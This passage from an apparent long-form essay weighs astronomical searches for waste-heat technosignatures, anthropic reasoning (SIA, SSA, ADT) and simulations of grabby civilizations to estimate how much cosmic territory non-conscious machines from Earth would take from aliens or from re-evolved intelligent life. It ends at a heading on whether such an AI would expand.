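Two searches from 2026 are much more sensitive. Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, set limits for 19,617 nearby galaxies. They treated all the infrared light from each galaxy as possible waste heat, which gives a safe upper limit because stars and dust must produce some of it. For a galaxy as bright as the Milky Way, the typical limit is 2 or 3 per cent of the starlight. If a survey of N galaxies finds nothing, the true share is below about 3/N with 95 per cent confidence. For this survey, that means at most about one nearby galaxy in 6,500 could be producing large amounts of waste heat. The method cannot identify a real case because it does not separate waste heat from the infrared light that dust emits.

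Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, tried to make that separation. They modelled the stars, dust and central black holes of 129 galaxies in 24 bands of light, from ultraviolet to infrared, and checked whether adding collectors to the models improved the fit. They tested the method by inserting 1,419 artificial signals into the data, and found that it could detect a civilization using 4 or 5 per cent of the starlight in an old, quiet galaxy. In a dusty spiral still forming stars, the civilization would have to use about 20 per cent. None of the 129 galaxies needed collectors to explain its light. Because the sample is small, this shows only that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies have collectors that capture a quarter of their starlight.

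Natural features of a galaxy can easily be mistaken for signs of a civilization, as M77 shows. When Curtis and colleagues included starlight collectors in their model of M77, the best fit had the collectors capturing 18 per cent of the galaxy's starlight. But M77 has a bright, dusty region around its central black hole, and excluding the centre lowered the estimate to 10 per cent, with an uncertainty range that included zero.

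Radio searches also suggest that expanding civilizations are rare. According to *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025), at most about one moderately large galaxy in a million hosts a society that broadcasts with the power of an entire galaxy.

These limits constrain the grabby model less than the sample sizes suggest. The typical galaxy in the survey by Huang and colleagues is about 280 million light years away, while Olson expects the nearest alien territory to be around a billion light years away. Expanding civilizations also fill whole regions, so neighbouring galaxies are not independent trials, and all of the nearby ones could easily lie in one gap between territories. If one civilization had filled most of them, it would probably have reached us too. The searches are better evidence against civilizations that each engineer their own galaxy and never leave it.

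Olson suggests that narrow but very deep surveys in many directions would be more suitable. Each expanding civilization's territory should cover a large patch of sky, so a few of these surveys might pass through a territory and detect some altered galaxies. Astronomers would not have to examine every galaxy out to that distance.

### Quiet expansion

All of these searches assume that expansion is conspicuous. The independent researcher Sergey Ivliev disputes this in a 2026 preprint, *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. He argues that a civilization with self-running industry in space would have good reasons to spread but few reasons to rebuild galaxies. It might want backups in case of disaster, archives of its knowledge, and observatories near living planets, all of which would take little energy. By his estimate, sending a 10-kilogram probe at one per cent of the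 speed of light takes 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, or about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, and at that speed probes could cross the galaxy in about ten million years. They could use little power, copy themselves only within limits and leave living planets alone. Their waste heat would be far too faint for any search of distant galaxies to detect.

If expansion is usually quiet, an empty sky is much weaker evidence of an empty universe. Hanson and colleagues accept part of this point, saying that if alien territory looks only slightly different from the rest of space, we can no longer infer from the empty sky how fast civilizations expand. Slower expansion would allow many more civilizations. In their model, halving the speed halves the average distance between civilizations, so eight times as many fit into the same volume.

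Ivliev stresses that the absence of aliens in our solar system is still evidence. If quiet civilizations had been common in the galaxy for billions of years, some of their probes should be here. He concludes that no old civilization with this ability arose close enough to reach us. The evidence is weak for now, because hardly anyone has searched the Moon or the asteroids for small, inactive machines. It also applies mainly to our galaxy, because his estimates cover travel between stars, not between galaxies.

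Ivliev's case is conceptual, and one of his own arguments counts against it. He doubts that all advanced civilizations would refuse to expand, because their values would differ and even one exception could spread across a large region. The same argument makes it just as doubtful that all of them would expand quietly. A single civilization that wanted as much energy as possible could change the appearance of many galaxies, so the lack of visible engineering remains evidence against large numbers of expanding civilizations of any kind.

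Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by a deadline, which exists because expanding civilizations stop new ones from appearing. Quiet expansion would also undermine that deadline. The expanding civilizations Ivliev describes leave living planets alone, so new civilizations could keep arising among them for as long as planets remain habitable, and our early arrival would need another explanation.

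How much conscious life would lose to non-conscious machines depends on how much quiet civilizations would have used. A civilization that kept only a few probes and archives in each galaxy would leave almost all of the galaxy's energy unused. Even if such civilizations were common, machines that took everything might deprive them of little that they would have turned into conscious life. The loss would be large only if some of them would later have used more of their galaxies, or if other conscious settlers would have used what they left.

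## How much of the territory others would have reached

If machines from Earth spread through the galaxies, they deprive other civilizations only of the galaxies those civilizations would have reached. The displaced share, s, is the fraction of the machines' territory that these galaxies make up. It depends mainly on how common expanding civilizations are, and searches of the sky are consistent with anything from no neighbours to thousands. Researchers have tried to narrow this range using the fact that we exist, but they disagree about what we can infer from it. Depending on who is right, s could be close to zero or above four fifths.

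### Reasoning from our own existence

Suppose a vast region of space is equally likely to be sparse, with one civilization like ours, or crowded, with ten that are too far apart to see each other. We see an empty sky, as every one of these civilizations would.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) weights each hypothesis by how many observers in our situation it predicts. The crowded hypothesis predicts ten times as many, so its probability rises from 50 to 91 per cent.

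Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we reason as if we had been picked at random from the observers who exist in a chosen class. If the class contains only civilizations like ours, we are equally typical whether our region is sparse or crowded, and the probability of crowding stays at 50 per cent. Now suppose the class also includes civilizations that arise much later, around long-lived stars. There might be nine of these in the sparse region and ten in the crowded one, where expanding civilizations leave little room for newcomers. Civilizations like ours would then make up one of ten in the sparse region but ten of twenty in the crowded one, so the probability of crowding rises to 83 per cent. Hanson and colleagues rely on this kind of reasoning when they explain our early arrival by a deadline.

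Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT) keeps the probabilities the same but changes how we count consequences. Civilizations exactly like ours will reason as we do, so each in effect decides for all of them. Suppose each civilization can carry out either project A, which produces 1 unit of benefit but only if the region is crowded, or project B, which produces 5 units but only if the region is sparse.

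| Method | Probability that the region is crowded | Expected benefit of A | Expected benefit of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 91% | 0.91 | 0.45 | A |
| SSA, counting only civilizations like ours | 50% | 0.5 | 2.5 | B |
| ADT with the total view | 50% | 5 | 2.5 | A |
| ADT with the average view | 50% | 0.5 | 2.5 | B |

On the total view, ADT multiplies the benefit of A by ten, because ten civilizations carry it out. This makes A twice as good as B, the same ratio as under SIA. On this view, ADT and SIA always agree on the relative value of actions. On the average view, the extra copies make no difference, because ten civilizations with one unit each are no better than one civilization with one unit.

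Someone who follows ADT can therefore believe that we are quite likely alone and still act as if we have neighbours. ADT gives them a reason to put more weight on cases where the machines would displace others when ranking outcomes, but no new reason to think that displacement would happen.

### Combining SIA with an empty sky

SIA favours universes with many civilizations like ours, but if too many of them had expanded, one would have taken our galaxy before we appeared. Olson's *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) showed that these two considerations together constrain the number of civilizations surprisingly tightly.

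Let α be the rate at which expanding civilizations appear and v their speed as a fraction of the speed of light. If we start out thinking every order of magnitude of α equally likely, the probability of each value is proportional to 1/α. SIA multiplies this by α, on the assumption that a fixed fraction of civilizations like ours go on to expand. By the formula for expanding spheres, the chance that nobody has yet reached our galaxy is e^(−1268αv³). Multiplying the three gives:

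**(1/α) × α × e^(−1268αv³) = e^(−1268αv³)**

The first two factors cancel, and what is left rules out large values of α and gives little probability to very small ones. Most of the probability therefore lies within about three orders of magnitude, however wide the initial range. On average over this distribution, expanding civilizations already hold half of all space, however fast they expand. Without SIA, the factor 1/α would remain, and most of the probability would go to universes with hardly anyone in them.

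Olson also calculates how much of the universe would stay empty forever if we searched the whole sky and found nobody. If civilizations expand at 80 per cent of the speed of light, the expected share is about 1 per cent. It is 5 per cent at half the speed of light, 43 per cent at a fifth and 86 per cent at a tenth. On this reasoning, the machines could take much of the universe without depriving anyone only if civilizations expand slowly.

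This is a lot to conclude from the fact that we exist. Critics of SIA describe a "presumptuous philosopher" who is so sure that life is plentiful that he keeps betting on it despite strong experimental evidence against it. Olson thinks the problem takes a slightly different form here. Our empty surroundings stop SIA from favouring ever larger numbers of expanding civilizations, but SIA still confines their number to a few particular orders of magnitude, and a philosopher who bet on that range could be presumptuous too. Olson considers SIA the weakest part of his argument. SSA's results, by contrast, depend on a choice of reference class that nobody knows how to make, and on guesses about how much life there will be in the very distant future.

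### Finnveden's simulation

Lukas Finnveden's 2019 simulation comes closest to measuring s directly. He used the same very wide uncertainty about how often life begins as Sandberg and colleagues, but centred it on a much lower rate so that his starting point would not favour his conclusion. He assumed that the fraction of civilizations that settle other galaxies lies between one in 10,000 and all of them, with each order of magnitude equally likely. In the simulation, a civilization appears about 4.55 billion years after its planet forms, as ours did, give or take a billion. Its probes travel at 80 per cent of the speed of light and get back up to speed every 300 million years.

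The simulation covers a sphere of about 400 billion galaxies, represented by some 100,000 random points. It runs from the Big Bang until the universe is about 60 billion years old, when very few planets still form. At every step, each empty point has a small chance of producing an expanding civilization, which spreads outwards and keeps whatever it reaches first. Finnveden left out any civilization that would have reached Earth by now, because none has. He ran the simulation 500 times for each possible frequency of civilizations, compared the results with when probes from Earth would arrive, and weighted the frequencies by SIA or, equivalently, ADT with the total view.

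Of every 1,000 galaxies that probes from Earth could reach, Earth gets to about 50 first. If Earth had sent nobody, other civilizations would eventually have reached 32 of those 50, and 18 would have stayed empty. These are the displaced share of 64 per cent and the 3.2 per cent of the reachable universe from the earlier calculation. (Finnveden's summary rounds the split between displaced and otherwise empty space to 70 and 30.)

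The estimate that 18 galaxies in 1,000 would otherwise stay empty is close to Olson's 1 per cent for the same speed. This agreement is a useful check on the arithmetic but only weakly supports the conclusion, because both calculations combine SIA with the same model of expanding spheres and a starting range that covers many orders of magnitude.

Finnveden repeated the simulation under other assumptions:

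| Assumption | Displaced share |
|---|---|
| Main case | 64% |
| Probes never get back up to speed | 51% |
| Expansion at half the speed of light, and we would have seen other civilizations | 56% |
| Civilizations appear 2 to 4.55 billion years after their planets form | 60% |
| Civilizations appear 4.55 to 8 billion years after their planets form | 73% |
| Planets form early and civilizations appear quickly | 49% |
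| Planets form late and civilizations appear slowly | 81% |

The results vary little because several of the assumptions have opposing effects that cancel out. If probes are ten times faster, for example, each civilization can reach a thousand times as much space. But civilizations from a thousand times as many planets could also have reached Earth by now, and since none has, expanding civilizations must be about a thousand times rarer. Earth's share therefore stays the same.

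Timing matters more, because SIA and ADT give more weight to scenarios in which most civilizations appear around now or later, when many can exist without any having reached us yet. Finnveden estimates that the late-planet case gets about 7.5 times as much weight as the main case, which in turn gets about 6 times as much as the early-planet case. If we start out 80 per cent confident in the main case and 10 per cent in each of the others, the average displaced share after this weighting is 72 per cent.

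Carl Shulman, who had written with Bostrom on what our existence implies about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, said he trusted the general range of the estimates more than the exact numbers. He also thought Finnveden's assumed chance that a civilization expands, which averages about 10 per cent, was too low. More importantly, he said that even if these numbers are roughly right, most of what we can expect to achieve on the total view might come from universes where we hardly overlap with aliens. Such universes are less likely under SIA, but Earth's civilization gets much more territory in them.

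Finnveden replied that he had little confidence in his figure for how common civilizations are, but much more in the average displaced share, which he would put between 30 and 95 per cent. His main doubts were whether travel between galaxies is possible, since without it the machines would displace no one, and whether life might have become common much more suddenly than he had assumed.

### Cook's model

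Tristan Cook examined the same question with a larger model in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022). The model combines the hard steps and deadlines of Hanson and colleagues with uncertainty about eight quantities, including the number of hard steps, the longest time any planet stays habitable and the fraction of civilizations that expand. Cook used three sets of starting assumptions, ranging from optimistic to pessimistic about how easily life evolves, and applied each anthropic rule to all three. The table gives the chance that we are alone in the observable universe in each case. The ADT figures are decision weights, not probabilities.

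| Rule | Life evolves easily | Middle case | Life rarely evolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| ADT with the total view | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| SSA, counting civilizations that have not expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, counting all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| ADT with the average view | 70% | 89% | 94% |

The choice between SIA and SSA affects the result far more than the starting assumptions do. Someone who accepts SIA should be almost certain that we have or will have expanding neighbours, even if life rarely evolves, while someone who accepts SSA should think this unlikely even if life evolves easily. Cook's figures changed by only a few percentage points when he allowed for the possibility that most observers like us live in computer simulations run by expanding civilizations.

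Cook describes two possible universes in detail. The first explains our situation best under both SIA and SSA. The second matters most to someone who follows ADT and holds the total view.

| | Best explains our situation | Matters most under ADT with the total view |
|---|---|---|
| Hard steps | 5, averaging 75 billion years each | 8, averaging 23 billion years each |
| Civilizations like ours that expand | 2.5% | 90% |
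| Expanding civilizations per observable universe | 7,000 | 150 |
| Share of the affectable universe that a civilization from Earth would hold | 0.1% | 31% |
| Typical wait before we see another civilization | 1.5 billion years | 20 billion years |

The affectable universe has about 4.5 per cent of the volume of the observable one, so it would contain roughly 300 expanding civilizations in the first case and 7 in the second. In the first case, other civilizations would have reached nearly everything that machines from Earth took, but the machines would take only a thousandth of the affectable universe. Most of the expected loss therefore comes from universes like the second.

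In the first universe, only one civilization in forty expands. SIA gives more weight to universes like this because civilizations that never expand leave room for many more like ours. Katja Grace noticed this effect in 2010, and it is called the SIA doomsday argument because it suggests that we probably won't expand either. It lowers p, the chance that machines from Earth take any territory, but raises the displaced share if they do.

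Hanson and colleagues, who implicitly use SSA, concluded that expanding civilizations are common. Cook also used SSA but could not reproduce this result, and attributes the difference to their use of two reference classes. To estimate the number of hard steps, they treat humanity as typical of civilizations on planets that stay habitable for about five billion years, which suggests three to eight steps. But to show that we are early, they compare us with all civilizations, including those on planets that stay habitable far longer.

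Neither reference class supports both parts of the argument. In the narrow class, there are many hard steps, but we are not particularly early, because planets like Earth will produce nearly all their civilizations within about 50 billion years. In the broad class, many hard steps and very long-lived planets would together make us extremely unusual, so under SSA our position is evidence against that combination. The simplest explanation is then that long-lived planets rarely produce civilizations, which removes the need for a deadline.

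The result therefore depends on how likely we think it is that planets around red dwarfs, the small, dim stars that burn longest, can support advanced life. If we were certain that they could, SSA would also favour the view that we have expanding neighbours. When Cook gave every parameter a wide prior and assumed that some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years, the chance that we are alone fell to 59 per cent. Also assuming that we might have failed to notice civilizations whose light has already reached us lowered it to 40 per cent.

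Anything short of certainty has much less effect. In another test, Cook gave a 0.3 per cent chance to the hypothesis that no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years. Under SSA, our position raised this to 55 per cent, and the chance that we are alone was still 58 per cent. Going from 0.3 to 55 per cent in this way is about as presumptuous as the philosopher's reasoning in the story, so SSA is not clearly the more cautious rule.

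A reader commenting on the forum copy of *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* suggested that planets of small stars might have less energy available to life, which would offset the advantage of their long lives. If so, a long habitable period would raise the chance of intelligence by less than the hard-step formula implies. That would help to explain why we orbit a star like the Sun, and would again reduce the need to assume a deadline. Astronomers could make progress on this question by finding out whether red dwarf planets keep their atmospheres. Under SIA, the answer would hardly change the chance that we have neighbours.

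### Evidential and causal decision theory

Maxime Riché's main estimate is that other civilizations would claim 84 per cent of the resources that Earth's civilization would otherwise take, and his conservative estimate is 64 per cent. Riché took the lower figure from Finnveden. He got the higher one by measuring the areas in one of Cook's published graphs, after first estimating it by eye at about 82 per cent. His estimates are useful for comparing the two models, but they are not a third piece of evidence that s is high.

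Cook's 84 per cent is higher partly because the model differs from Finnveden's on when and how life appears. Cook's model treats when the universe became habitable as uncertain, and in the universe that best explains our situation, intelligent life could not appear until 8 billion years after the Big Bang. Finnveden's estimate also rises, to 81 per cent, when life appears late.

Riché's figure gives more weight to universes where Earth's civilization would hold more territory. If he weights universes only by the number of civilizations like ours, he gets 90 per cent. The loss formula measures territory, so his first, lower figure is the right one to use.

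Both estimates assume that we count the decisions of our copies. Evidential decision theory allows this, because our choice is evidence of what they will choose. Causal decision theory counts only what our own choice causes, and we cannot influence copies in distant parts of the universe. Riché finds that if we keep our initial probabilities and ignore the copies, the displaced share is at most 1 per cent on Finnveden's assumptions and at most 50 per cent on Cook's. These limits are each model's probability of a universe with more than about three civilizations per reachable region. The true figures are probably lower, because Earth would take the most territory in universes where it has no rivals.

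Riché's claim can hold for people who accept causal decision theory if they also accept SIA, so his conclusion that it mostly fails for them is too strong. SIA directly raises the probability of a crowded universe, before any decision is considered, which means we need not count copies. Finnveden's 64 per cent is then an ordinary expected value for the share of Earth's eventual territory that others would have reached. To put that share near zero, a person has to reject both SIA and evidential reasoning about copies, or hold something like the average view.

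Riché suggests that evidential decision theory should dominate the choices of people who are unsure which decision theory is right. If we have a huge number of copies, our choices matter vastly more under evidential than under causal decision theory, so even a small chance that the evidential theory is correct could outweigh everything else. He admits that the argument is not fully rigorous. It assumes that we can add up stakes across theories that differ on what to count, and it would favour any theory, however implausible, that multiplied our influence enough.

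Uncertainty between SIA and SSA has a less dramatic effect. Suppose we give each a 50 per cent chance, that Finnveden's figures hold if SIA is right, and that we are certainly alone if SSA is right. The machines then take 5 per cent of the reachable universe under SIA and all of it under SSA, or 52.5 per cent on average. They displace others from 3.2 per cent of the reachable universe under SIA and from none of it under SSA, or 1.6 per cent on average. The displaced share falls to 3 per cent of the territory taken, but the expected loss only halves, from about 330 million galaxies to about 165 million. The share is low because the machines might take a great deal of empty space, which harms no one.

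### What late arrival costs

If machines from Earth never set out, other civilizations will later reach some of the galaxies those machines would have reached. Other galaxies will have receded out of reach by then, but the simulations already account for this when they calculate s.

The volume a civilization can reach shrinks slowly as galaxies recede. Cook calculates that waiting a century before expanding at half the speed of light reduces it by 0.0000019 per cent, or about one part in five billion a year, which matches Ord's figure. A century's delay may lose no galaxies, because they come in clusters with wide gaps between them. Over billions of years, the loss is large. A civilization that set out five billion years ago could have reached 2.7 times the volume that we can. In about 100 billion years, travellers will be unable to leave their own group of galaxies, and ours contains only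 a little more than fifty.

The value of d, the fraction lost because others arrive late, depends first on how much later they would reach each galaxy than our machines would. Suppose that neighbours in every direction would reach Earth T years from now, travelling at the same speed as our machines. The two sides would meet halfway, so the delay would be zero at the border and T years at Earth. Most of a sphere's volume is near its edge, where the delay is short, so the average across the territory is only a quarter of T, before allowing for the expansion of space. The average delay would be one billion years if the neighbours would take 4 billion years to reach Earth, and 10 billion years if they would take 40 billion.

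Riché's estimate of 6 per cent for d assumes an average delay of 20 billion years in the 30 per cent of cases where he thinks delay matters much. He focuses on orange dwarfs, which are somewhat smaller than the Sun, because many Sun-like stars would burn out before even the machines reached them. He takes the lifetime of an orange dwarf to be 100 billion years, so a delay of 20 billion years wastes a fifth of its light.

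The figures for the lifetime of orange dwarfs and the average delay both look too high. Cook gives orange dwarfs a lifetime of only 15 to 30 billion years, which would make the loss several times larger. But even if the neighbours would take 40 billion years to reach Earth, the longest wait in Riché's range, the average delay by the calculation above would be 10 billion years rather than 20. With that delay and a lifetime of 22.5 billion years, 44 per cent of the light is wasted, and d is about 13 per cent.

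Technology could make the loss much smaller. A star turns only a tiny fraction of its mass into light, so nearly all of its matter remains after it burns out, some in the remnant and some in gas the star has shed. A civilization that could gather this matter, feed it into a black hole and collect the energy released as it falls in would lose little by arriving after the star had died. A civilization that depended on starlight alone could easily lose half the value or more by arriving late, especially in regions where most of the light comes from stars like the Sun.

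With d at 13 per cent, the open universe in the hundred-galaxy example scores 56 using Finnveden's displaced share and 73 using Riché's higher share, compared with 57.6 using the original numbers. If late arrival halves the value, the scores fall to 32 and 42. All four scores are probably somewhat too high, because the waits are longest in sparse universes, where the machines also take the most territory.

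## Whether intelligent life could arise again on Earth

Even if there are no aliens, conscious life might later use the galaxies that machines would take. If a disease killed every human but spared other animals, another species could eventually evolve intelligence, build spacecraft and settle other star systems. An AI that dismantled the Earth for material, or surrounded the Sun with collectors and left the planet in the dark, would end that possibility. Harling (2020), in *X-risks to all life v. to humans*, argued that a catastrophe's effect on other species should therefore influence how much effort people put into preventing it.

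Ord calls the possibility of intelligent life arising again on Earth a kind of safety net, but he told Big Think that it is "a much smaller chance than people imagine". The chance depends on how long Earth stays habitable and on how much would have to evolve again in that time.

### The time left

The Sun brightens as it ages and will make Earth too hot for life long before it swells into a red giant about five billion years from now. Most studies have expected plants to run out of carbon dioxide before they overheat. Rain dissolves silicate rock faster in a warmer climate, and the reaction removes carbon dioxide from the air and eventually buries it in the sea floor. This cools the planet but leaves less carbon dioxide for plants to grow. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) recounts that plants lasted only another 100 million years in a 1982 model,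 but 900 million in a 1992 model. The later estimate was longer because maize, sugar cane and some other plants can live on as little as 10 parts per million of carbon dioxide, about a fortieth of today's level.

Recent estimates are longer still. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, found that if temperature affects the weathering of rock only weakly, as newer data suggest, plants may die from heat rather than a lack of carbon dioxide, 1.6 to 1.86 billion years from now. Haqq-Misra and Wolf used a three-dimensional climate model, which predicts less warming from a brighter Sun than simpler models do. If weathering keeps the temperature steady by removing carbon dioxide, plants that need 10 parts per million of the gas would last 1.35 billion years, and any that can survive on 1 part per million would last 1.84 billion.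 If carbon dioxide stays constant, the average temperature would pass 50 °C, too hot for most land plants, after 1.68 billion years, and 65 °C, too hot for all of them, after 1.87 billion.

Large animals probably have less time than the toughest plants, since an average temperature of 50 °C would be deadly to anything like a human almost everywhere on Earth. They also need oxygen. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) estimates that people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level, judging by the highest permanent settlements, and that an open fire needs about 88 per cent. Photosynthesis supplies the oxygen, so as plants declined, oxygen might fall too low for fire while some plants were still growing. A billion years is a reasonable working figure for how long Earth will remain habitable for intelligent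 land animals, though a species that depends on fire could have less time.

### What evolution would have to repeat

A catastrophe that leaves apes alive sets evolution back much less than one that leaves only microbes.

| Most complex survivors | What would have to evolve again | Time our ancestors took from that stage |
|---|---|---|
| Apes | Language and advanced technology | About 6 million years |
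| Small mammals | The above, plus large brains and hands or something like them | At least 66 million years |
| Simple animals | The above, plus backbones and life on land | More than 540 million years |
| Single cells with a nucleus | The above, plus animal bodies | 1.6 to 1.9 billion years |
| Bacteria | The above, plus complex cells | More than 3.5 billion years |

Birds are another possible starting point, since crows already use tools, but their forelimbs are wings. Octopuses use tools too, but a species that lives underwater cannot light a fire or smelt metal.

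A disease that killed only humans would leave apes, although a virus able to kill every human might well infect our closest relatives. A large asteroid impact might leave only small mammals, as the one that killed the dinosaurs did. Reducing Earth to bacteria would be much harder, and would probably end the prospect of another civilization. Evolution would then have less than two billion years to repeat a process that first took more than 3.5 billion. Some bacteria produce oxygen, so evolution might not have to wait for oxygen to build up in the air again, but it would still have to be much faster.

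The times in the table may not be typical, because humans would not be here to measure them if their ancestors had failed. If the human case were typical, so that apes took an average of six million years to produce a civilization, the chance of it not happening again in a billion years would be about 1 in 10⁷².

### Intelligence as a rare accident

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, tried to correct for this. They assumed that intelligence requires several transitions in a fixed order. Their fullest version has four: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction, and intelligence with language. In their model, each transition occurs at a constant average rate once the previous one has happened. They started by treating every order of magnitude for the time each transition takes as equally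 likely, from about five minutes (roughly how fast bacteria can divide) to 10¹⁹ years.

For each set of possible waiting times, they then calculated how likely the dates from fossils and genes were, and divided this by the chance that all the transitions would fit into Earth's habitable lifetime. The division corrects for the fact that only planets where every transition succeeded have anyone to study the dates.

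With this correction, Earth's history is evidence against short average waiting times but hardly any evidence against very long ones. A transition that took a billion years on Earth probably does not take a hundred million on average. But it could take a trillion years on average, or a trillion times longer still, because it would happen at much the same date on the rare planets that succeed. In the version with four transitions, more than 99.9 per cent of the final probability goes to waiting times that would give a planet like Earth less than a 1 per cent chance of producing intelligence. About 89 per cent goes to waiting times that would make the chance less than 1 in 10²⁴, and the observable universe has roughly 10²⁴ stars.

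Much of this pessimism comes from the starting assumptions. Before it used any dates, the four-transition version of the model gave an 82 per cent probability that the chance of success was below 1 per cent, and a 29 per cent probability that it was below 1 in 10²⁴. We cannot tell from the dates whether a transition is very slow or almost impossible, so the result depends on the maximum average wait the model allows. With three transitions and a maximum of about six billion years, the model would give a 50 per cent probability that the chance of intelligence was above 10 per cent. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider so low a maximum unreasonable. They point out that if a transition needs N independent yes-or-no features to come together at random, the chance of the right combination is 2⁻ᴺ, which quickly becomes tiny as N grows.

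The result also concerns the whole sequence of transitions, most of which the survivors of a catastrophe would already have completed. Even if life starts on only one planet in 10²⁴, it has already started here. If mammals survive, only the last transition has to happen again. If the average wait for that transition is β and the remaining time is T, the chance that it happens in time is 1 − e^(−T/β). With a billion years left, the chance is 92 per cent if the average wait is 400 million years, 20 per cent if it is 4.5 billion and about 1 per cent if it is 75 billion.

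Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe a dispute about the origin of language that affects how long intelligent life might take to arise again. Some researchers think language developed gradually, much as eyes did, because each improvement was useful. Apes or other clever animals might then have a good chance of developing it again. Others think it appeared suddenly, as a by-product of changes that happened for other reasons. In that case, a repeat could require an improbable combination of mutations.

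The self-indication assumption (SIA), which favours hypotheses that predict more observers like us, would largely overturn the pessimistic result. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that SIA rules out extremely slow transitions, but they set it aside because it has other strange consequences. Even under SIA, intelligence is not likely to evolve again. In Cook's model, the universe that best explains our situation under SIA has five hard steps averaging 75 billion years each. If intelligence is one of those steps, mammals would have only about a 1 per cent chance of evolving it again.

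The longer estimates of Earth's future slightly weaken the case for hard steps. In the simplest model, the habitable time left after intelligence appears is about the planet's total habitable life divided by n + 1, where n is the number of hard steps. Earth has been habitable for about 4.2 billion years, so the best estimate of n is about four if it has 1 billion years left and about two if it has 1.87 billion. Graham and colleagues note this implication, but even if there were only two hard steps, one of them could be the step that apes would have to repeat.

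### The case against hard steps

Mills and colleagues propose that there may be no hard steps. People usually infer that a transition was improbable because it seems to have happened only once, but there are other explanations. It may have happened several times, with only one set of descendants surviving. Or the first species to make the transition may have prevented others from following by taking up the available food and space.

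One of their examples is photosynthesis in plants. Plant cells capture sunlight with small structures descended from bacteria that another cell took in more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired similar structures from different bacteria 90 to 140 million years ago. Scientists know of just three such species of *Paulinella*, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly not know that the event had happened twice.

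Mills and colleagues attribute the late arrival of humans to changes in the environment. The air has held enough oxygen for people only for about the last 400 million years, or 9 per cent of Earth's history. If intelligence was likely to evolve once conditions allowed it, its late arrival is not evidence that it was improbable. They also suggest that several human relatives might have developed human-like intelligence if our species had not taken over their niche, perhaps driving Neanderthals and others extinct. If so, human extinction would reopen that niche.

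But competition with humans cannot explain why no other species built a civilization during the hundreds of millions of years before humans existed. Neanderthals were also so closely related to humans that they provide little evidence about whether mice or crows could evolve similar intelligence. Mills and colleagues say an earlier industrial species might have left no recognizable trace, but there is no evidence that one existed.

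Accounting for oxygen does not remove the problem of selection either. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version of their model in which the last two transitions had to wait for an oxygen-rich atmosphere. This made faster transitions more plausible, but the model still gave a probability of more than 60 per cent that the chance of intelligence arising is less than one in a trillion. They also argue that an alternative model has to explain why complex cells and other earlier transitions took so long, as well as why intelligence did. Mills and colleagues offer environmental explanations for several of these transitions, but say they have not disproved the hard-steps model.

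*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) discusses their proposal but argues for two bottlenecks, the genetic code and symbolic language. These closely resemble the two hard steps that the physicist Brandon Carter suggested when he introduced the idea in 1983. Any surviving life would already have the genetic code, but even apes would have to develop symbolic language.

Mills and colleagues suggest testing their view by looking at the atmospheres of Earth-like planets. If oxygen turned out to be common on old ones, the early steps would look easier. But it would be only weak evidence about the step from mammals to a civilization, which only signs of alien technology would test directly.

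### Fuel and metals

A later species might evolve intelligence but struggle to industrialize, because humans have already used much of the coal, oil and rich ore that was easiest to reach. No human society has built a modern industrial economy without fossil fuels. But charcoal can smelt iron, and rivers and wind can drive machines, so the shortage might slow a new species without stopping it. Even a delay of 100,000 years would hardly matter, since Earth might stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years.

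Geological processes would also restore some of the resources humans used. They keep concentrating metals into new ores, although the metal in our ruins would be useful only until rust and burial put it out of reach. Where erosion removes a tenth of a millimetre of rock a year, it removes a kilometre in ten million years, exposing coal and ore that were too deep to be worth mining. New coal forms over tens of millions of years. The fuel shortage would therefore be worst if apes' descendants were ready to industrialize within a few million years.

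### A universe without aliens

Suppose that no aliens are within reach and that a catastrophe kills humans but spares other mammals. If intelligence has a 40 per cent chance of evolving again, and the new civilization would have a 50 per cent chance of settling other galaxies, the chance that conscious settlers eventually come from Earth is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. They would start from the same planet as the machines, so they could reach almost everything the machines would have taken. The displaced share is therefore about 0.2 rather than zero. If the settlers would use the galaxies as well as humans would, the open universe in the hundred-galaxy example scores about 20.

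Without rivals, machines expanding at 80 per cent of the speed of light could take all of the roughly ten billion galaxies within reach. A displaced share of 0.2 would then mean an expected loss of two billion galaxies, about six times the loss implied by Finnveden's simulations. But if intelligent life would take 75 billion years on average to arise again, the displaced share falls below 0.01 and the expected loss falls to about 65 million galaxies.

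A delay of a few hundred million years would matter little, because the reachable universe shrinks slowly. Waiting 100 million years would put about 2 per cent of it out of reach, waiting 300 million about 6 per cent, and waiting a billion about 18 per cent. The delay would also waste little starlight, since a star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years. Delay matters more if aliens exist, because they might arrive before the new species was ready to leave Earth.

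We have better reason to expect experience in descendants of apes or other mammals than in aliens, because their brains would share much of the evolutionary history of ours. Their civilization could still lose control to non-conscious machines, as ours would have in this scenario. If half of such civilizations did so before expanding, and their machines then took the same territory, the open universe's score would fall from 20 to 10.

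## Whether a non-conscious AI would expand and keep others out

The loss also depends on p, the chance that the AI expands and holds its territory. Riché puts the chance of expansion at 50 per cent. Whether that is reasonable depends on how hard it is to travel between galaxies and what an AI would gain by doing so. An AI that expands may also have to defend its territory against others who want it.

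### Sending probes to other galaxies

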